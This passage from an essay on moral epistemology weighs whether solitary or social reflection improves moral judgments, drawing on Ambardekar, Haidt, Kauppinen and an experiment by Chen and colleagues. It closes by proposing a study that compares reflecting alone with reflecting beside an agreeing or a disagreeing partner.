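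This reply works better for questions about whether an act is wrong than for questions about what one values. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to push the man can look again at the case, as the detective looks again at the evidence. Poor self-knowledge is a more serious problem for people who wonder what they value, because they are asking partly about their own minds. They could still look at things outside their minds, such as what they have given up for other people and which of their choices they regret.

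Reflection may also change nothing, because people who examine their own beliefs tend to approve them. Ambardekar is willing to grant this about people who reflect alone, but he replies that reflection is often social. People seldom disagree with themselves, whereas another person can raise an objection they would never have thought of, and is harder to ignore. He therefore thinks that, under the right conditions, people are more likely to change their minds for the better when they reflect with others than when they reflect alone. He does not claim that social reflection is reliable overall.

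Haidt also expects discussion to change more minds than private thought, and Kauppinen's dialogue depends on a second person who asks about other cases. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, people became less sure of their judgments after seeing how strangers had voted, without seeing any of the strangers' reasons. Someone who gives in during a conversation may have heard a good objection or may just dislike arguing.

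Researchers could separate these by having some people reflect alone, some with a partner who agrees with them, and some with a partner who disagrees. Everyone would then answer in private, and again a month later with the cases in a new order. If the answers of people who had faced disagreement were steadier and depended less on the order, that would support Ambardekar's view, but it wouldn't prove that those answers were morally right. Researchers could check reliability directly only on questions with known answers, such as who committed a staged theft, and people who reason well about a theft may not reason as well about whether to push a man off a bridge.
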